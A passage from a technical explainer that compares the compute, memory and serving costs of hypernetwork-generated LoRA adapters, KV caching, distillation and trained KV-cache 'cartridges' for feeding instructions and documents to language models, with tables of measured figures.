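| Adapter, generated once and stored | 0.827 |

These figures cover only the input. Writing the answer costs extra in every row.

Caching makes a large difference in the break-even formula. Charakorn and colleagues trained their hypernetworks for about ten hours on one H100 GPU when they compared training methods. If that GPU sustains 400 TFLOPs per second, an assumed round number, meta-training takes about 14 million TFLOPs. The hypernetwork saves that much computation after about 23 million queries if the description would otherwise be uncached, but only after about nine billion if it would be cached. Saving computation on two-sentence descriptions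 is therefore a poor reason to meta-train a hypernetwork. The reason to do it would be better answers, but the generated adapters did only slightly better than one shared adapter.

Caching helps only if the cached text comes at the start of the prompt and stays exactly the same, and if the cache remains in memory or loads quickly. Adapters can also prevent prompts from sharing a cache. Keys and values depend on the weights, so a cache computed with one adapter is generally wrong for another. Suppose 128 customers have different instructions, but all their conversations begin with the same 2,000-token introduction. If the instructions come after the introduction in the prompt, the customers can share one 262 MB cache on Mistral 7B. If each customer's instructions are put in an adapter instead, the introduction needs 128 caches, which take up 34 GB.

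Agents appear to gain more because they call the model many times per task. On the seen split of ALFWorld, *LatentSkill* reduced the input from about 1,210 tokens per step to 440. A cache would also avoid most of that repetition, since the skill text is the same at every step, but it would not shorten the agent's output. With the adapter, the agent wrote about 340 tokens per step for 28.4 steps, or 9,700 tokens per task, compared with 15,400 for the prompted agent. The difference was smaller on the unseen split, where the agent wrote about 16,000 tokens per task with the adapter and 18,100 with the prompt. The adapter's training on o3's records may explain part of this reduction in output.

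### Storage

The table compares what an engineer might store for Mistral 7B at 16 bits (two bytes) per number.

| Stored item | Size |
|---|---|
| The formatting rule as text | About 100 bytes |
| Activation vector for one layer | 8 KB |
| KV cache of the 20-token rule | 2.6 MB |
| KV cache of a 48-token description | 6.3 MB |
| Rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices | 6.8 MB |
| KV cache of 256 tokens of examples | 34 MB |
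| KV cache of a 4,000-token style guide | 524 MB |

At 131 KB per token, the cache is larger than the adapter only when the text exceeds the 52 tokens calculated earlier. A typical Text-to-LoRA description is shorter than that.

The threshold rises with the size of the adapter. *LatentSkill*'s adapters change all seven types of matrix in Qwen3-8B and hold about 21.8 million numbers each, as many as the model's cache holds for 296 tokens. The skills took up about 770 tokens of the prompt, so these adapters still reduce memory use by a factor of 2.6, whereas a small adapter replacing a long manual could reduce it by a factor of hundreds.

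An adapter can save a lot of memory on long documents. In the needle test for Doc-to-LoRA, Charakorn and colleagues found that the base model needed more than 12 GB of extra memory to read 128,000 tokens, compared with less than 50 MB with the adapter. At that length, however, the adapter no longer retrieved the needle reliably, and the text was far beyond the base model's context window.

Disk space is cheap, so GPU memory is usually the limit, and it only needs to hold the adapters in use. *vSFT* suggests that a provider could keep everything else as text and generate adapters on demand. For a passage of a few hundred tokens, that replaces megabytes of storage with about a tenth of a second of computation per use.

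### Doc-to-LoRA against ordinary distillation

Charakorn and colleagues timed both methods on one H200 GPU. The table shows the results for 100 SQuAD passages. Scores are relative to the base model's score when the passage is in its prompt.

| Method | Relative score | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.866 | 0.09 |
| Distillation, 20 generated questions | 0.506 | 129 |
| Distillation, 50 generated questions | 0.601 | 312 |
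| Distillation, 100 generated questions | 0.650 | 631 |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 | 9 |

Each generated question adds about 6.3 seconds, including the time a larger model takes to write it. Distillation is slow mainly because it involves writing questions and answers and then training on them, and a training step takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass on the same text. The last row is fast because it uses one question and skips the writing, but each new question would take another nine seconds.

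On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose documents can run to 32,000 tokens, memory matters as well.

| Method | Relative score | Seconds per document | Extra memory for the update, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.857 | 0.21 | 11.5 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.844 | 0.55 | 3.8 |
| Distillation, 5 generated questions | 0.704 | 73 | 79.4 |
| Distillation, 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 465 | 59.9 |
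| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.901 | 40 | 7.8 |

The run with five questions probably needed more memory than the longer run with 25 because it processed all its questions together instead of in small batches. An engineer with a smaller GPU could therefore use small batches to reduce distillation's memory use, though the run would take longer.

For a text that someone will use once, the relevant comparison is with putting the text in the prompt, because nobody would spend ten minutes training an adapter by distillation to answer one question. Doc-to-LoRA has to run the base model over the document before its hypernetwork can start, so it takes more computation than prompting to answer a single question. Making the adapter also took more memory than prompting, which needed about 1 GB extra to answer questions about these long documents. The adapter helps only from the second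 question on, or when the text is too long for the prompt.

For a text that people will use for months, the quality and cost of each answer matter more than ten minutes of preparation. Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation to overtake Doc-to-LoRA when it uses hundreds or thousands of questions per text. At the measured rate, 1,000 questions would take about an hour and three quarters, which is a short time for a manual that thousands of customers consult. On MultiFieldQA, distillation with only 25 questions already scored 0.528 in about seven minutes, compared with 0.481 in 0.2 seconds for Doc-to-LoRA. For future work, Charakorn and colleagues also suggest generating an adapter first and then improving it by distillation.

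Doc-to-LoRA's speed is most useful between these extremes, for texts that change every day or arrive by the thousand, such as each customer's case file.

### Paying for meta-training again

The time per document leaves out meta-training, whose cost varies widely.

| Training run | Base model | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-LoRA | Mistral 7B | One H100, about 10 hours | 10 |
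| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma 2 2B | Eight H200s, about 5 days | 960 |
| Internalizer, final stage | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 64 H200s, about 3 days | 4,600 |

The figure for Text-to-LoRA is for the shorter runs of roughly 160,000 steps. The best-scoring version trained for up to a million steps, which would have taken about 60 hours at the same speed. *LatentSkill* trained on eight H100s, with ten passes over 171,000 skill documents and ten over the 737 agent records. All of these runs used far less compute than the 23,600 GPU-hours of the enlarged *SHINE* and the half-size CLIK.

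Doc-to-LoRA's 960 GPU-hours are about 3.5 million GPU-seconds. By the second break-even formula, it takes less total GPU time than distillation with 100 questions after about 5,500 passages, or after about 550 if distillation uses 1,000 questions. Both numbers are probably too low, because the 960 hours seem to cover only the training run and not the generation of its questions and answers.

These passages also have to arrive before the base model changes, because Doc-to-LoRA needs a new hypernetwork for each base model. A company that switches models every six months would have to convert about 30 passages a day to break even with distillation using 100 questions. Distilled adapters also stop working when the model changes, so the company would have to train them all again. With a retrained hypernetwork, it could regenerate all 5,500 in about eight minutes. Prompts carry over without retraining,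 although the company should still test them on the new model.

Devine and colleagues reduce the compute needed to move their hypernetwork to another model by reusing its central part. Moving it to a model with 284 billion parameters still took the 4,600 GPU-hours listed in the table. They expect later moves between large models to take much less compute than training from scratch, but they have not tried one yet.

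### Serving many adapters at once

A single merged adapter does not slow the model down, but using a different adapter for each user makes batching difficult. A GPU works efficiently when it handles many users' requests together, because it can multiply all of them by the same matrix W in one operation. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the users' separate adapters cannot be part of that operation.

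The problem is worst while the model is generating answers. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), servers usually process the prompts of only one to four requests at a time, and the length of each prompt is known, so they can load the next adapters in advance. During generation, the batches are much larger and the length of each answer is unknown.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured the slowdown on H100 GPUs with vLLM, a widely used serving program. They kept the batch at 256 requests and used rank-8 adapters. Increasing the number of different adapters from 8 to 128 raised the time to generate one token for every request from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds with Mistral 7B, and from 21.9 to 48.8 with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Each Mistral 7B user's output therefore slows from about 28 tokens per second to about 12.

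If each of the 256 requests instead has its own 48-token description in the prompt, the descriptions add about 1.6 GB to the cache. An H100 reads about three terabytes per second from memory, so reading the extra cache takes roughly half a millisecond per token, compared with 44 milliseconds for the additional adapters. At this scale, moving short instructions from the prompt into adapters can make the service much slower.

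Long texts reverse the result. If every request has its own 4,000-token text, each text takes up 524 MB of cache, so the 32 GB that Li and colleagues reserved for the cache holds only 61 texts. Adapters for those 61 texts would take up about 0.4 GB.

Much of the slowdown comes from the software rather than the adapters' arithmetic. For each adapter, vLLM schedules enough GPU work for the whole batch, even if only a few requests use that adapter. An adapter with ten requests needs one block of 16 rows but gets 16 blocks, and the other 15 start and stop without doing any work. When Li and colleagues matched the work to the number of requests per adapter, throughput with 128 adapters rose by a factor of 2.4 on Mistral 7B, without skipping any of the adapters' computation.

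They gained more speed by switching each adapter off partway through the answer. A small predictor estimates when the base model can finish alone, and the keys and values already in the cache stay there. Together, the two changes raised throughput to 3.0 times that of vLLM on Mistral 7B. Accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on average across two models and four tasks: mathematics, database queries, medical questions and science questions. In these tasks, the first tokens may determine how the rest of the answer goes. That may not be true of a formatting rule, which the model has to follow to the end of the answer.

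The 128 adapters in these tests were copies of four, and the requests were spread evenly across all 128. When 24 of the adapters received about 80% of the requests, as might happen if some customers' adapters were more popular, vLLM became faster and the advantage over it fell to a factor of 2.2. Li and colleagues also turned off the caching of shared prompts, so their tests don't compare adapters against cached instructions.

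Loading an adapter that isn't already in GPU memory adds a further delay. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review, describes Predictive-LoRA, a system that cut this delay by up to 68% by forecasting demand and loading popular adapters early. Smaller adapters also help. *Scute* (2026) serves formats in which only a few vectors are specific to each customer. It kept 1,024 customers' adapters on a single RTX A6000 GPU and sustained 1.5 times the request rate of the same adapters converted to LoRA. *Zhyper* would suit this approach because it generates only 512 numbers per description, or about 1 KB per adapter, and shares the rest.

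### Storing a trained KV cache instead

An engineer can spare the model from rereading a long text by training a small KV cache instead of putting the text into the weights. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) do this for each collection of documents. They start with a fixed number of key and value vectors, far fewer than the text would produce, and adjust them by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. At query time, the software loads this "cartridge" in place of the text's own cache.

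The cartridge is trained by context distillation on question-and-answer conversations that the model generates about parts of the text. A cartridge trained only to predict the text memorised it perfectly in 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but the model then did poorly on questions that required anything other than recitation.

On collections of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges trained with the quizzes matched the quality of prompting on average. They used 38.6 times less memory, which allowed 26.4 times the peak throughput when many users had different texts. Methods that compress an existing cache without such training lost quality quickly once they shrank it by more than half. In one test, the model translated from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook that didn't fit in the prompt. A cartridge made from the whole textbook beat prompting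 with its first 130,000 tokens.

Cartridges are still much larger than adapters. On Mistral 7B, the ordinary cache of a 100,000-token report takes 13 GB, so at the same ratio a cartridge would take about 340 MB, the size of about 50 of the small adapters. However, the generated adapters described earlier usually perform well below the prompted model on long documents. Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained a LoRA version of their cartridges, and the KV version did better, both on questions like those in training and on different ones.

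A cartridge also avoids the batching problem, because every request uses the same weights and serving programs already manage a separate cache for each user. Cartridges can be combined without further training, which lets the model answer questions about several documents. The main drawback is that each collection of documents needs its own training run, so a cartridge suits a codebase or a set of legal documents that people query for months, but not a letter that has just arrived.

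A hypernetwork could remove that training run. In a small experiment with Qwen3-4B, Charakorn and colleagues changed Doc-to-LoRA's output from an adapter to a KV cache the size of 20 tokens. Retrieval in the needle test was nearly perfect for texts of up to 8,000 tokens, then declined gradually. The model only has to retrieve a single number in this test, so it is too early to say whether generated caches can hold a whole document better than generated adapters.
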